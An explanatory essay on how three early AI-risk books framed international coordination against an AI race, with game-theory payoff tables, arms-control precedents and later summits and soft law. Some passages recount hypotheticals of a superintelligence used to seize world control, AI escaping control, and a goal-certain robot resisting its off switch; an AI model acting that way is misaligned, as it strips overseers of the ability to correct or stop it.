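# Early AI risk books' hopes for international coordination, and what governments have agreed since

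## The three books and the race they feared

International coordination on artificial intelligence is the effort of states to agree on rules for building and using advanced AI systems. Three popular books brought the idea to a wide public: *Life 3.0* (2017) by the physicist Max Tegmark, *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord. All three authors took seriously the prospect of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. They feared that people might lose control of it and argued that the danger calls for cooperation between countries. Since 2023 governments have held AI summits, opened testing institutes and signed a European treaty on AI and human rights, and the United States and China have begun to talk. But as of October 2026, no known international agreement limits the development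 of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

### The authors and their readers

Tegmark is an MIT professor who moved from cosmology to AI. He co-founded and leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology. His book came out on 29 August 2017, according to Knopf Doubleday's *Media Center*. Penguin Random House (2018) marketed the paperback as a New York Times bestseller, and Barack Obama put it on his list of favourite books for 2018. Much of the book describes possible futures, from a libertarian utopia to human extinction, and Tegmark leaves readers to decide which they would like.

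Russell teaches computer science at Berkeley, directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) there, and co-wrote the leading AI textbook. CHAI's *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019) announced his book on 8 October 2019. *Book Review* (2020), on the blog Slate Star Codex, gave the book's existence as much weight as its contents, calling the book "crystallized proof that top scientists now think AI safety is worth writing books about". But David Leslie, reviewing it in Nature, was not convinced that a second intelligent species would ever arrive, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected in the New York Times that a truly intelligent machine would naturally have common sense and social judgment.

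Ord, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *The Precipice* (2020) about existential risk in general, meaning any risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. He estimated the total risk over the next century at one in six, and the risk from AI that does not share human aims at one in ten, more than every other source combined.

Much of what the three wrote about races goes back to Nick Bostrom, who directed Ord's institute. His *Superintelligence* (2014) described how rival projects might each give up safety for a better chance of winning.

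### Why rivals might cut safety work

In the AI race that these books warn about, several projects are close to building a very powerful AI, and the first to finish stands to gain enormously. Because testing takes time, each project has a reason to test less, especially if it suspects that the others are already doing so. *Superintelligence 28*, a chapter summary for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists what he expected from collaboration: more safety, slower progress, less damage from conflict, an exchange of ideas about safety, and a fairer division of the gains. He also thought that countries could agree most easily while none of them knew who would come out ahead, but that few of them would think the matter important at that stage.

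Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, expected governments to take over the work eventually and thought a race between the US and China was a reasonable possibility. In a later revision, he added a point missing from Bostrom's list. Rivals who hide their safety ideas from each other will also hide their capability ideas, which slows everyone down. Tomasik could not tell which effect was larger.

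Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the white paper of a 2018 workshop, judged that AI might be a harder case for international coordination than nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is rarely attractive in itself, even to the attacker, whereas whoever builds AI can expect to profit. Enriching material for a bomb also takes distinctive equipment, on sites that satellites can see, while a dangerous AI project may look much like a harmless one. They added that a race could start a war before anyone finished, because a country that merely suspected a rival was close to a decisive system would have a strong incentive to stop it.

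### Two developers and three sizes of danger

A small example shows what has to be true for such a race to happen. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Developers A and B each choose to be careful or fast. If both are careful, each gets 3 points. If only one is fast, the fast one gets 4 and the careful one gets 1. If both are fast, each gets 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer gets one more point by going fast, whatever the other does, so both go fast and get 2 points each instead of 3.

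We now add a catastrophe that would hurt both developers, whichever of them caused it. Its expected loss is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do, and both developers subtract that loss from their payoffs. A's payoff comes first in each cell of the tables.

With a small danger, the expected loss is 0.5 if one developer races and 1 if both do.

| Small danger | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
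| A careful | 3, 3 | 0.5, 3.5 |
| A fast | 3.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Racing is still the better choice in every case. If its rival is careful, A gets 3.5 from going fast and 3 from being careful; if its rival goes fast, A gets 1 from going fast and 0.5 from being careful. The catastrophe makes the outcome worse for both sides without changing what either chooses.

With a middling danger, the loss is 1.5 if one races and 2 if both do.

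| Middling danger | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| A fast | 2.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Now A's best choice depends on B. If B is careful, A gets 3 from care and 2.5 from speed. If B is fast, A gets −0.5 from care and 0 from speed. Both developers prefer the outcome where both are careful, and neither has a reason to leave it once they are there, but each will be careful only if confident enough that the other will be too. If p is the chance that B is careful, A expects 3p − 0.5(1 − p) from care and 2.5p from speed, so care is the better choice when p is above one half.

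With a great danger, the loss is 2 if one races and 4 if both do.

| Great danger | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| A fast | 2, −1 | −2, −2 |

A developer always does better by being careful. Even if its rival is racing, staying out (−1) is better than joining in (−2), because a second racer makes the catastrophe much more likely.

Care is the better choice against a careful rival if the loss from one racer is more than the 1 point gained by speed, and against a fast rival if a second racer adds more than 1 point to the loss.

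The developers act on the danger they believe in, which may not be the real one. Suppose A expects the small danger and B the middling one. A races whatever B does. B can predict this, and by its own estimate it gets 0 from racing too and −0.5 from holding back, so it also races, knowing the risk. An inspector would not have helped B, which already knew that A would race, but evidence that changed A's mind about the danger might have.

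Suppose instead that both expect the middling danger, but neither can see into the other's laboratories. They agree about the risk but lack assurance that the other would keep an agreement, and they can get it only through verification, which means checking each other's compliance. Changing beliefs about the danger and providing assurance about the rival are therefore separate problems, and progress on one may not help with the other.

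Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, place the great powers in the middling case, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the premises of people who want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed. If so, they argue, a rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres and chip factories before the system was finished. A system able to beat any army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people who commanded it would hold more power than a democracy could survive. States that understood these dangers would race only if they expected others to. The argument is clever because it counts the harm from war and lost liberty, and so does not need a high estimate of the chance that machines escape control. But it depends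 heavily on states being well informed. Leaders who believe in the military advantage and doubt the danger are still playing the small-danger game.

The essay *Against racing to AGI* describes a situation close to the one in the great-danger table. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as a person in every area.) It argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and that the prize may be smaller than the racers think, since it is doubtful that the winner could dominate everyone else. The essay concludes that racing is in nobody's self-interest.

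The two-by-two tables simplify the race. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubted that safety and capability trade off as neatly as Bostrom's model assumes. Customers may prefer a careful firm, and a system that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. In the example, that would lower a lone racer's payoff of 4. If it fell below 3, a developer would have no reason to race against a careful rival, even if no catastrophe followed. Real developers also choose how much safety work to do, not just whether to do it. According to the same summary, a winner who does no safety work may take over a world worth nothing, so many models of the race predict too little safety work rather than none.

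In the small-danger case, both developers would still rather have 3 each than 1 each. A penalty of more than half a point for racing would make care the better choice for both, but somebody would have to detect the racing and impose the penalty, which promises alone cannot do.

### Promises, treaties and five levels of coordination

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a state or company that no court or treaty body can enforce. A binding agreement creates duties under international law, but only for the states that have ratified it. Negotiators first agree on a text. Governments then sign it, which shows that they intend to join and obliges them not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, though its main duties do not yet apply. Each government then seeks any approval its own law requires, which in the United States usually means a two-thirds vote of the Senate, and ratifies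 the treaty, formally consenting to be bound. The treaty enters into force when enough states have ratified it. The text specifies how many states are needed, and sometimes which ones.

A treaty can stall at any of these points. More than 180 states have signed the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states, including the United States and China, ratify it. By 2025 it was still not in force.

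A treaty can also be in force without anyone checking that states comply. The convention banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it. Tomasik nevertheless counts biological weapons among the technologies that states have successfully banned.

What states do together about AI can be sorted by how much it obliges anyone to do:

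1. Talks. Officials meet and exchange views, and owe each other nothing afterwards.
2. Shared facts and tests. Governments pool evidence about what AI systems can do, for instance through joint scientific reports or through AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced systems.
3. Voluntary commitments. States or companies say in public what they will do.
4. Binding duties. A treaty in force requires something of its parties.
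5. Verified limits on development. Parties accept a ceiling on what anyone may build, and can check that the others stay under it.

Talks and shared tests mostly influence beliefs about the danger. Assurance about a rival would come from verified limits. The levels need not come in order, and a higher level is not always worth more than a lower one, since a binding treaty may require very little or cover something other than frontier AI.

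Researchers disagree about whether anyone could verify limits on AI. Duettmann and colleagues thought it questionable in 2018, largely because nobody knew how much hardware a dangerous system would need. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They assume a project quite distinct from civilian AI and so large that only a state with data centres and chip factories could attempt it. Inspectors have been able to monitor that sort of project in the past. Their case weakens if dangerous systems turn out to be cheap to build, or to grow out of ordinary commercial ones.

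### What existed between 2017 and early 2020

When the books appeared, governments had gone no further than talks on autonomous weapons and voluntary commitments to a few general principles. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. A group of government experts began formal meetings on them in Geneva in November 2017, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. The group produced eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019, and the talks continued after 2020. In May 2019 the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and several other countries adopted principles under which AI systems should be robust, transparent and respectful of human rights. The following month the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. Both sets of principles were recommendations and did not limit what anyone could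 build. Governments had not yet held an AI summit, and no state had an AI safety institute.

National plans were more common. Duettmann and colleagues listed strategies from nine countries, including China, France, India, Japan and the United Kingdom, and at least 15 more governments were exploring policies. Many plans aimed for national leadership in some part of AI, and most did not mention AGI as a goal.

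The race between states was still largely a forecast. A 2017 survey by Seth Baum, which the white paper summarises, found 45 projects trying to build AGI. Just over half were in the United States, and nearly all the rest were in allied countries. Most belonged to universities or companies, few had military connections, and many shared staff or worked together. Duettmann and colleagues took this as a sign that the field was fairly cooperative. But when the Trump administration announced a committee on AI in 2018, it said that it would not limit itself with "international commitments rooted in fear of worst-case scenarios".

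## What the books asked researchers and governments to do

All three authors wrote far more about why advanced AI might be dangerous than about what countries should do about it. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) discussed a possible international treaty in about two pages of chapter 3, all of them about weapons. Russell covered governance in a few pages near the end of *Human Compatible*, and Ord's recommendations on AI take up four lines of an appendix. Most of their requests were modest, and some were addressed only to scientists.

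### The Asilomar principles

Tegmark first sought agreement among researchers. In January 2017 his Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers, along with economists, lawyers and philosophers, to Asilomar, the California conference centre where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. The guests adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of them. Tegmark reprinted the list in the epilogue of *Life 3.0*.

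Two of the principles are about races. The Race Avoidance Principle calls on teams developing AI to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The AI Arms Race Principle calls for avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The names are easy to confuse, and Conn (2017) explains in a footnote to *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* that the arms race principle covers only weapons, while competition between companies falls under race avoidance.

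Conn asked several researchers what they thought of the arms race principle. They all wanted to avoid such a race, but some doubted that the principle would help. Dan Weld of the University of Washington complained that it had no operational form. He pointed out that it takes two to race and each side can blame the other. A country could deny that it was racing, make its weapons more accurate anyway, and tell its rival to relax. Bart Selman of Cornell said that whether the world can avoid a race may be a much harder question than whether it should. He thought the principle was mainly valuable for starting a discussion between countries, like earlier ones about atomic and biological weapons. Anca Dragan of Berkeley assumed that international treaties would be necessary.

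Weld's complaint also applies to race avoidance. In the middling-danger example, both developers already want what the principle describes, but neither has a reason to believe the other will act on it. A public promise might help a little, since a rival whose leading researchers have all signed may look more trustworthy than one whose researchers have kept silent. But a developer that planned to race would also have good reason to sign, so a signature is weak evidence. The researchers also signed as individuals, which did not commit their employers or governments to anything.

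Following one of these principles would not require following the other. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia who campaigned for a weapons ban, told Conn that armies would at first field "stupid AI" that could not tell soldiers from civilians and would be easy to hack. A country could refuse to build such weapons and still work as fast as possible towards superintelligence.

### A ban on autonomous weapons

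In July 2015 Tegmark and Russell wrote an open letter against autonomous weapons, which Tegmark reprinted in chapter 3. They warned that if any major military power pushed ahead with these weapons, a global arms race would be almost inevitable. Unlike nuclear weapons, they argued, autonomous weapons don't need expensive or hard-to-get materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply, and they would sooner or later reach the black market and then terrorists, dictators and warlords.

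Tegmark wanted signatures that nobody could dismiss as coming from pacifists. He paid workers on an online jobs site $54 to find the email addresses of hundreds of fellows of the main professional association for AI. One fellow, Walsh, agreed to write to the rest. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed, including six past presidents of the association, as did over 17,000 other people. In August 2017, the month *Life 3.0* came out, more than 100 robotics experts wrote to the United Nations asking for a ban, according to the press round-up in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI August 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

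Tegmark then asked whether there should be a treaty, but did not settle whether it should cover only weapons that kill or also those that injure, for example by blinding people. He also left open whether it should ban developing, producing or owning the weapons. The 2015 letter opposed only offensive weapons, so a ban on its terms would have let states keep automatic anti-aircraft guns and missile defences. But a defensive weapon that is easy to move into enemy territory might be used to attack. A treaty would also be hard to enforce, because a drone that delivers parcels is not very different from one that delivers bombs.

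Some critics thought these problems made a treaty hopeless. Others proposed making the weapons ethical instead, so that they would attack only enemy soldiers. In a part of the chapter that Gizmodo published as *Why Banning Killer AI Is Easier Said Than Done*, Tegmark replied that somebody would have to enforce the ethics too, and that ensuring an enemy's weapons always behave ethically is no easier than ensuring the enemy never builds them. He also pointed out that his opponents were inconsistent. They thought trained soldiers from civilised countries followed the laws of war so badly that robots would do better, yet they trusted dictators and terrorists never to use robots in ways that break those laws.

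The point about enforcement is strong because an inspector cannot see from the outside how a drone will choose its targets, and its owner can change the software after the inspection. With a factory or a stockpile, inspectors at least have physical evidence to look for.

### Biological weapons as the model

Tegmark cited the treaties on biological and chemical weapons to show that a ban can be worth having even if some states cheat. He wrote that many experts considered these treaties valuable, though hard to enforce, because the stigma they created limited the weapons' use. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, an article in the journal Orbis, supports him. It notes that only one state, Syria, had recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and that scientists could not admit to working on them. It concludes that the ban probably greatly reduced the weapons' influence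 on world affairs, despite the Soviet Union's large-scale violation.

This is good evidence that stigma reduces open work on a weapon, but weaker evidence that it reduces secret work, since stigma gives a government a reason to hide a programme as well as a reason to drop it. Secrecy does have drawbacks, because a government cannot easily threaten anyone with a weapon it denies having, and its scientists cannot publish their findings or recruit openly.

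At a dinner in 2016, Tegmark asked Henry Kissinger, who had been President Nixon's national security adviser, about his part in the United States' decision to support the ban on biological weapons. Kissinger said he had persuaded Nixon that a ban would be good for American security. The United States was already a superpower because of its conventional and nuclear forces, so it had more to lose than to gain from a worldwide race in biological weapons. Russell joined the conversation, and they discussed how the same argument applies to autonomous weapons, because the main winners from a race would be small rogue states and terrorists, who could buy the weapons once somebody else had developed them.

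The argument is persuasive for autonomous weapons but applies poorly to frontier AI. Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention opened for signature, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. In terms of the two-developer example, restraint was the better choice for the United States whatever its rival did, and a country in that position could accept a treaty without inspectors. A country that leads in frontier AI would give up some of its strength by holding back, so it would need the assurance about its rivals that the biological weapons convention never offered. Cost is another difference, since Tegmark and Russell feared weapons so cheap that anyone could buy them, whereas the most capable AI systems are so expensive to develop that few countries can compete.

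Other rules also support the convention. *Bio Plus X* (2019), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), calls it the central instrument of biological arms control and lists what complements it: export and import controls, laws and guidelines on laboratory safety and security, regulations for transporting dangerous goods, and arrangements for monitoring new technology. Even with all of these, SIPRI found that coverage of AI and robotics in biology was limited and often indirect. Frontier AI had hardly any comparable rules in 2017, so a short treaty on the same model would have had little to support it.

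The precedent fits Tegmark's approach best in the role scientists played. The biologist Matthew Meselson was a key force behind the convention and behind American ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans biological warfare. Tegmark interviewed him for the Future of Life Institute's podcast *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons with Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark*. But Meselson had known Kissinger at Harvard and could put his case directly to the people around Nixon, which is access that thousands of signatures do not guarantee.

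### When global control goes wrong

In chapter 4 Tegmark made a more general case for handing power to a higher authority, using the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. Cheats can ruin cooperation in a large group, so the members may all gain by giving up some power to an authority that can punish cheating. People do this when they let governments enforce laws, and cells do it when they let an immune system kill cancerous ones. The arrangement lasts only if both the authority and its members benefit. Citizens may overthrow a government that gives them too little in return for their obedience.

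He thought a world government might already be stable in this sense. He imagined a world where everyone shares the same language, culture, values and level of prosperity, and where nations form a federation with police but no armies. He wrote that today's technology would probably be enough to coordinate such a world, although the real population might be unable or unwilling to switch to it.

The same chapter describes what an all-powerful authority could do. It starts from the book's opening story, in which a small team inside a company builds a superintelligence and uses it to take over the world. A chief executive with aims like Hitler's or Stalin's could use the system to read every message and listen to every call. Everyone could be made to wear a bracelet that reports where they are and what they say, and that can inject a poison. An automated force would obey orders to massacre people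 that human police might refuse, so overthrowing such a state would be virtually impossible. The story involves no treaty, but an authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban on AI research might want many of the same tools.

Chapter 5 sets out twelve possible worlds after the race to build human-level AI. In four of them somebody prevents the building of new superintelligences:

- **Gatekeeper.** People create a superintelligence whose goal is to stop anyone creating another, while interfering as little as it can. Technological progress stalls forever.
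- **Benevolent Dictator.** A superintelligence runs the world for the good of its inhabitants. It forbids them to harm each other, make weapons or build a rival, and watches them through bracelets.
- **1984.** A surveillance state run by humans bans certain kinds of AI research.
- **Reversion.** Humanity returns to a pre-technological way of life, in the style of the Amish.

The Gatekeeper and the Benevolent Dictator are superintelligences, so neither offers a way to avoid building one. The other two worlds avoid superintelligence, but people lose either their freedom or modern technology. A fifth world, the Egalitarian Utopia, has free people and no superintelligence, but it depends on abolishing property rather than on an agreement between countries. Tegmark included no world in which ordinary states limit AI by treaty, inspect each other's data centres and otherwise carry on much as before.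 He said his list was not exhaustive, so he may not have thought such a world impossible. But he presented a worldwide limit on AI to his readers mainly as a dictatorship.

How much surveillance a limit would need depends largely on how much computing power a dangerous system requires. In chapter 3, Tegmark compared two estimates. Simulating a human brain would take about 10^17 operations a second, roughly what the world's fastest supercomputer could do in 2016, at a cost of about $300 million. But the roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated the brain's computing capacity at only about 10^13 operations a second, which a $1,000 computer could match in 2015. Tegmark stressed that nobody knew how much computing power human-level intelligence would need.

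These estimates of the computation needed to run a system differ by a factor of ten thousand. If it takes a supercomputer, inspectors can enforce a ban by visiting a small number of large buildings, but if a home computer is enough, enforcement could mean watching millions of people, which is much closer to the world of 1984. Training a system takes far more computation than running one, so inspectors might be able to monitor training at large sites even if finished systems ran on cheap machines. They would then have to stop the finished systems from leaking.

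### Russell's case against the race

In chapter 4 of *Human Compatible*, Russell repeated the case against autonomous weapons. His main concern was scale, because a small group can launch as many weapons as it can afford if no human has to supervise each one. Tegmark reported that Russell expected smarter weapons to need less material, firepower and money for each person they killed. Russell feared bumblebee-sized drones that could kill people by shooting them in the eye. With such weapons, anyone who wanted to commit a massacre would no longer have to find many people willing to take part. In September 2026, ministers were still calling on states to begin negotiating the treaty Russell and Tegmark wanted.

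In chapter 6, on the debate over superintelligence, Russell answered the objection that nobody can control research. According to *Book Review*, he gave examples of people controlling it, such as the ethical agreements on the use of gene editing. These examples show that control is sometimes possible, but gene editing was an easier case than AI because few companies or armies stood to gain much from editing human embryos, while many hoped to profit from AI.

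Russell did not ask anyone to stop AI research. He ended the chapter with a passage from Slate Star Codex, the blog that later reviewed the book. According to the passage, sceptics and believers agree on more than they think. Neither side wants to panic or ban AI research, and both think a few bright people should start working on the problem. In 2019, even a leading advocate of taking the danger seriously could present a ban on AI research as something no sensible person proposed.

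Russell objected to the idea that nations are in a race that one of them will win. He argued that one country's gain from human-level AI need not be another's loss, because a country that shared the technology would still have it. In his view, racing to build it before anyone knows how to control it would be a disaster for everyone, including the country that got there first.

This is the great-danger case, so a government that accepted Russell's argument would hold back without a treaty. Like the argument of *The Manhattan Trap*, his argument fails to persuade leaders who doubt the danger. It is also stronger when countries want prosperity than when they want power, because two countries can both use the same medical discovery, but neither can share a military advantage over the other without losing it.

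### The rule that nobody could write

In chapter 10, Russell admitted that he could not yet offer governments a rule they could apply to keep AI under control. A law requiring AI systems to be safe and controllable would have had no force, because those terms had no precise meaning and engineers had no established method for meeting the requirement.

Russell's own research illustrates the difficulty. He wanted to build machines that treat orders as evidence of what people want, and remain uncertain about it, rather than simply carrying the orders out. *Book Review* gives the example of a robot ordered to make paperclips. If it starts turning its owner's dog into paperclips and the owner lunges for the off switch, the robot treats this as evidence that it has misunderstood and lets itself be switched off, whereas a machine certain of its goal would have a reason to resist.

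But such a machine has to begin with some idea of what people might want. In an example of Russell's that the reviewer describes, a person values a paperclip at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays, but a robot gathers a lot of evidence for 80 cents. If the robot never considered that the value might depend on the day, more evidence would never correct it. A robot that considered every possibility, down to the minute and the room the person was standing in, would never learn anything general. Russell conceded that no working system solved this kind of problem.

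No inspector could have measured whether an AI system had considered the right range of human wishes, whereas a nuclear inspector can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium and compare the figure with a limit. If a treaty on frontier AI requires a definition of safety first, researchers must finish much of their work before diplomats can start negotiating.

States could set limits without such a definition. They could restrict how much computing power anyone uses to train a system, or ban certain kinds of system until somebody shows that they are safe. An inspector could check the amount of computing power without knowing what makes a machine trustworthy. States could agree on limits like these sooner than on the standard Russell hoped for, but the limits would be cruder, since they would sometimes stop a harmless project and might miss a dangerous one.

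Russell also recognised that a safe design would not protect anyone from people who chose not to use it. A terrorist or criminal gang has no reason to follow a safety standard, and may work in a country that does not enforce one. Even after researchers solved the technical problem, governments would still have to find and stop such people.

### Existential security

In chapter 7 of *The Precipice*, Ord set a much larger goal that he called existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. He estimated the risk over the next century at one in six. If it stayed at that level in every century, humanity's chance of surviving ten centuries would be (5/6)^10, or about 16 per cent. Cutting the risk to one in a hundred per century would raise that chance to about 90 per cent, but the chance of surviving a hundred centuries would still be only 37 per cent. Protection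 therefore has to be permanent, rather than last only through one dangerous period.

In the introduction, Ord wrote that existential risks require people to coordinate globally and across generations in ways they have not yet achieved. Countries usually learn to regulate a technology from its accidents. Aviation rules, for example, are good partly because investigators study every crash. Nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards, so Ord wanted institutions that act on foresight.

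Ord and Tegmark both told the story of the Soviet submarine B-59, which came close to firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The captain wanted to fire, but an officer named Vasili Arkhipov refused his consent. Tegmark used the story to argue for keeping humans in control of weapons. Ord emphasized how lucky it was that Arkhipov, who commanded the whole flotilla, happened to be on that submarine. On any of the other three, the captain could have fired with only the political officer's agreement. Humans were in control on all four submarines, so human control alone would not have made them safe.

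### Four lines in an appendix

Ord's practical proposals are in Appendix F, which lists about fifty recommendations for policy and research, four of them about AI. He recommended fostering international collaboration on safety and risk management, exploring options for governing advanced AI, doing technical research on aligning AI with human values, and doing technical research on other aspects of safety, such as secure containment. Only the first mentions other countries, and Ord did not say which of them should collaborate or what they should do together.

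*Thoughts on Toby Ord's policy & research recommendations* approves of the list on the whole but finds its balance odd. Ord made many recommendations about risks that were small by his own estimates, and few or none about some that were large.

| Risk | Ord's estimate for the next century | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| AI that does not share human aims | 1 in 10 | 4 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 6 |
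| Other risks from human activity, including dystopias | 1 in 50 | 0 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 7 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 8 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

Except for dystopias, Ord made more recommendations for the risks he considered smaller. He thought AI was a thousand times more dangerous than all natural risks combined, but made fewer than half as many recommendations for AI as for natural risks. The commentator suggested he may have wanted to include only concrete steps people could take immediately, and may not have known of many for the less familiar risks.

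The wording of the appendix supports that explanation. On nuclear weapons, Ord wanted the United States and Russia to restart their treaty on intermediate-range missiles and renew New START before it expired in February 2021. He also wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency to have more capacity to verify that countries were keeping their agreements. On climate change, he asked the United States to rejoin the Paris Agreement. All these requests concerned existing agreements or institutions. No treaty on advanced AI existed in 2020, so he could not ask anyone to strengthen one.

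Ord's most specific request was about biological weapons. He wanted governments to bring the Biological Weapons Convention into line with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own inspectors. He asked them to raise its budget from $1.4 million to $80 million, increase its staff to match, and give it the power to investigate suspected breaches. Tegmark and Russell held up the same treaty as a success, while Ord thought it badly needed repair. The two judgements are compatible, since a ban can create a useful stigma and still fail to catch a determined cheat. But anyone who wants to copy the convention for AI has to decide whether stigma is enough, and it would not be if one hidden project could cause an existential catastrophe.

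Some of the appendix's general recommendations would also cover AI. Ord suggested exploring new international institutions, "both incremental and revolutionary", to reduce existential risk. He wanted each major power to appoint a senior official responsible for existential risks realistically foreseeable in the next 20 years. He also wanted efforts to make war between the United States, Russia and China less likely, which would weaken one of the motives for an AI race.

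The boldest proposal was to investigate whether deliberately or recklessly exposing humanity to a risk of extinction could become an international crime. Such a law might one day apply to the head of an AI company, but it would face the same obstacle as Russell's missing rule. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular system had threatened human survival and that its developer had ignored the danger, while experts disagreed about whether such systems could be dangerous at all.

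The empty row in the table also matters for any plan to build strong global institutions. Ord counted it as an existential catastrophe if humanity became permanently locked into a failed world, and the surveillance state in Tegmark's chapter 5 might be such a world. Yet Ord made no recommendation aimed specifically at preventing one. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's policy & research recommendations* points out this gap and expresses hope that someone will fill it.

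### The requests compared

The table sorts the main requests into the five levels of coordination: talks (1), shared facts and tests (2), voluntary commitments (3), binding duties (4) and verified limits on development (5). Where an author asked only for research into an idea, the table gives the level states would reach if they adopted the idea.

| Book | Request | Who would act | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
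| *Life 3.0* | Cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety | AI developers | 3 |
| *Life 3.0* | Avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons | Researchers and states | 3 |
| *Life 3.0* | Ban offensive autonomous weapons by treaty | States | 4 |
| *Human Compatible* | Ban lethal autonomous weapons | States | 4 |
| *Human Compatible* | Stop treating human-level AI as a race to win | States and developers | 1 |
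| *Human Compatible* | Work out how to build controllable AI, so that rules can follow | Researchers | 2, if countries share the results |
| *The Precipice* | Foster international collaboration on AI safety | Unspecified | 1 or 2 |
| *The Precipice* | Explore options for governing advanced AI | Unspecified | Open |
| *The Precipice* | Explore new institutions for existential risk | States | Open |
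| *The Precipice* | Investigate making reckless extinction risk a crime | States | 4 |
| *The Precipice* | Give the Biological Weapons Convention money and powers to investigate | States | 5, for biological weapons |

The requests at level 4 concern weapons or existential risk in general, and the only one at level 5 concerns biology. For frontier AI itself, the authors asked for promises, research and collaboration. None of them drafted a treaty on it or worked out which systems a treaty should cover, what inspectors would look for, or which countries would have to join. Tegmark and Russell later campaigned for binding limits on the most capable systems. Ord reassessed the risks in 2024, after governments had begun to act.

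## The case for starting with voluntary steps

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk at a conference in California on 4 February 2024, Ord reviewed what had changed since he finished his book. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month. In May 2023, several of the best-known AI scientists warned of human extinction. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Ord called this an "amazing shift", in just 16 months, in what politicians would take seriously. But the race had also grown worse. Microsoft and Google were now competing to put language models into their products, and Ord feared that they would push AI laboratories into riskier releases. He welcomed the improved governance but judged the overall picture mixed.

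Near the end of the talk, he said the world might reach existential security by establishing international norms first, then treaties and governance. He said this would not be quick, but there could be substantial progress over decades. He was speaking of existential risk as a whole and gave no timetable for AI. Defenders of a gradual approach to AI reason similarly. They see declarations, shared science and voluntary promises as the normal first stage of international law, and think it is far too early to call that stage a failure.

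### Norms before treaties

The best precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a non-binding text that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. The two main treaties that grew out of it opened for signature in 1966 and came into force in 1976. The declaration's lack of legal force in its early years was a poor guide to what it would lead to.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that a General Assembly declaration on AI could play a similar role. Its argument is partly practical. Treaties are slow to negotiate and ratify, and Carnegie expects them to be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, but states can agree on principles now and build them into the work of international bodies later. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, also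 want the UN to lead, through an inclusive dialogue among states.

The human rights case shows that a declaration can lead to a treaty, but many other declarations never did, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Carnegie itself expects any text that every country can accept to reflect the lowest common denominator.

A norm may help even if no treaty follows. Suppose that in the middling-danger example A puts the chance that B will be careful at 40 per cent. A expects 0.9 points from care and 1.0 from speed, so it races. If a public promise by B raises the chance to 60 per cent, A expects 1.6 from care and 1.5 from speed, so it chooses care. This takes no court or inspector, but A has to believe the promise. In the small-danger example the promise would make no difference.

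### Measuring before regulating

Russell could not give governments a safety rule because nobody knew how to define or measure what it would require. Defenders of voluntary steps think governments have to solve this problem first. Carnegie calls a common base of scientific knowledge a precondition for cooperation, since private companies develop most advanced systems and share too little about them.

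The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988, four years before they agreed on the UN climate convention. The IPCC assesses the evidence without telling countries what to do, which helps rivals accept its findings. But each round of its reports takes six or seven years, and an AI report that took that long would be out of date when it appeared. Carnegie therefore recommends continuous assessment, perhaps by several small panels, with a public register of new capabilities and a way to warn governments of dangers as they emerge.

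Voluntary rules can also serve as experiments. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), describes soft law, meaning rules without legal force, as a "living laboratory". Governments and companies can try out audits or risk assessments before the law requires them. BIICL admits that enforcement is the main weakness, because compliance usually depends on reputation and public scrutiny.

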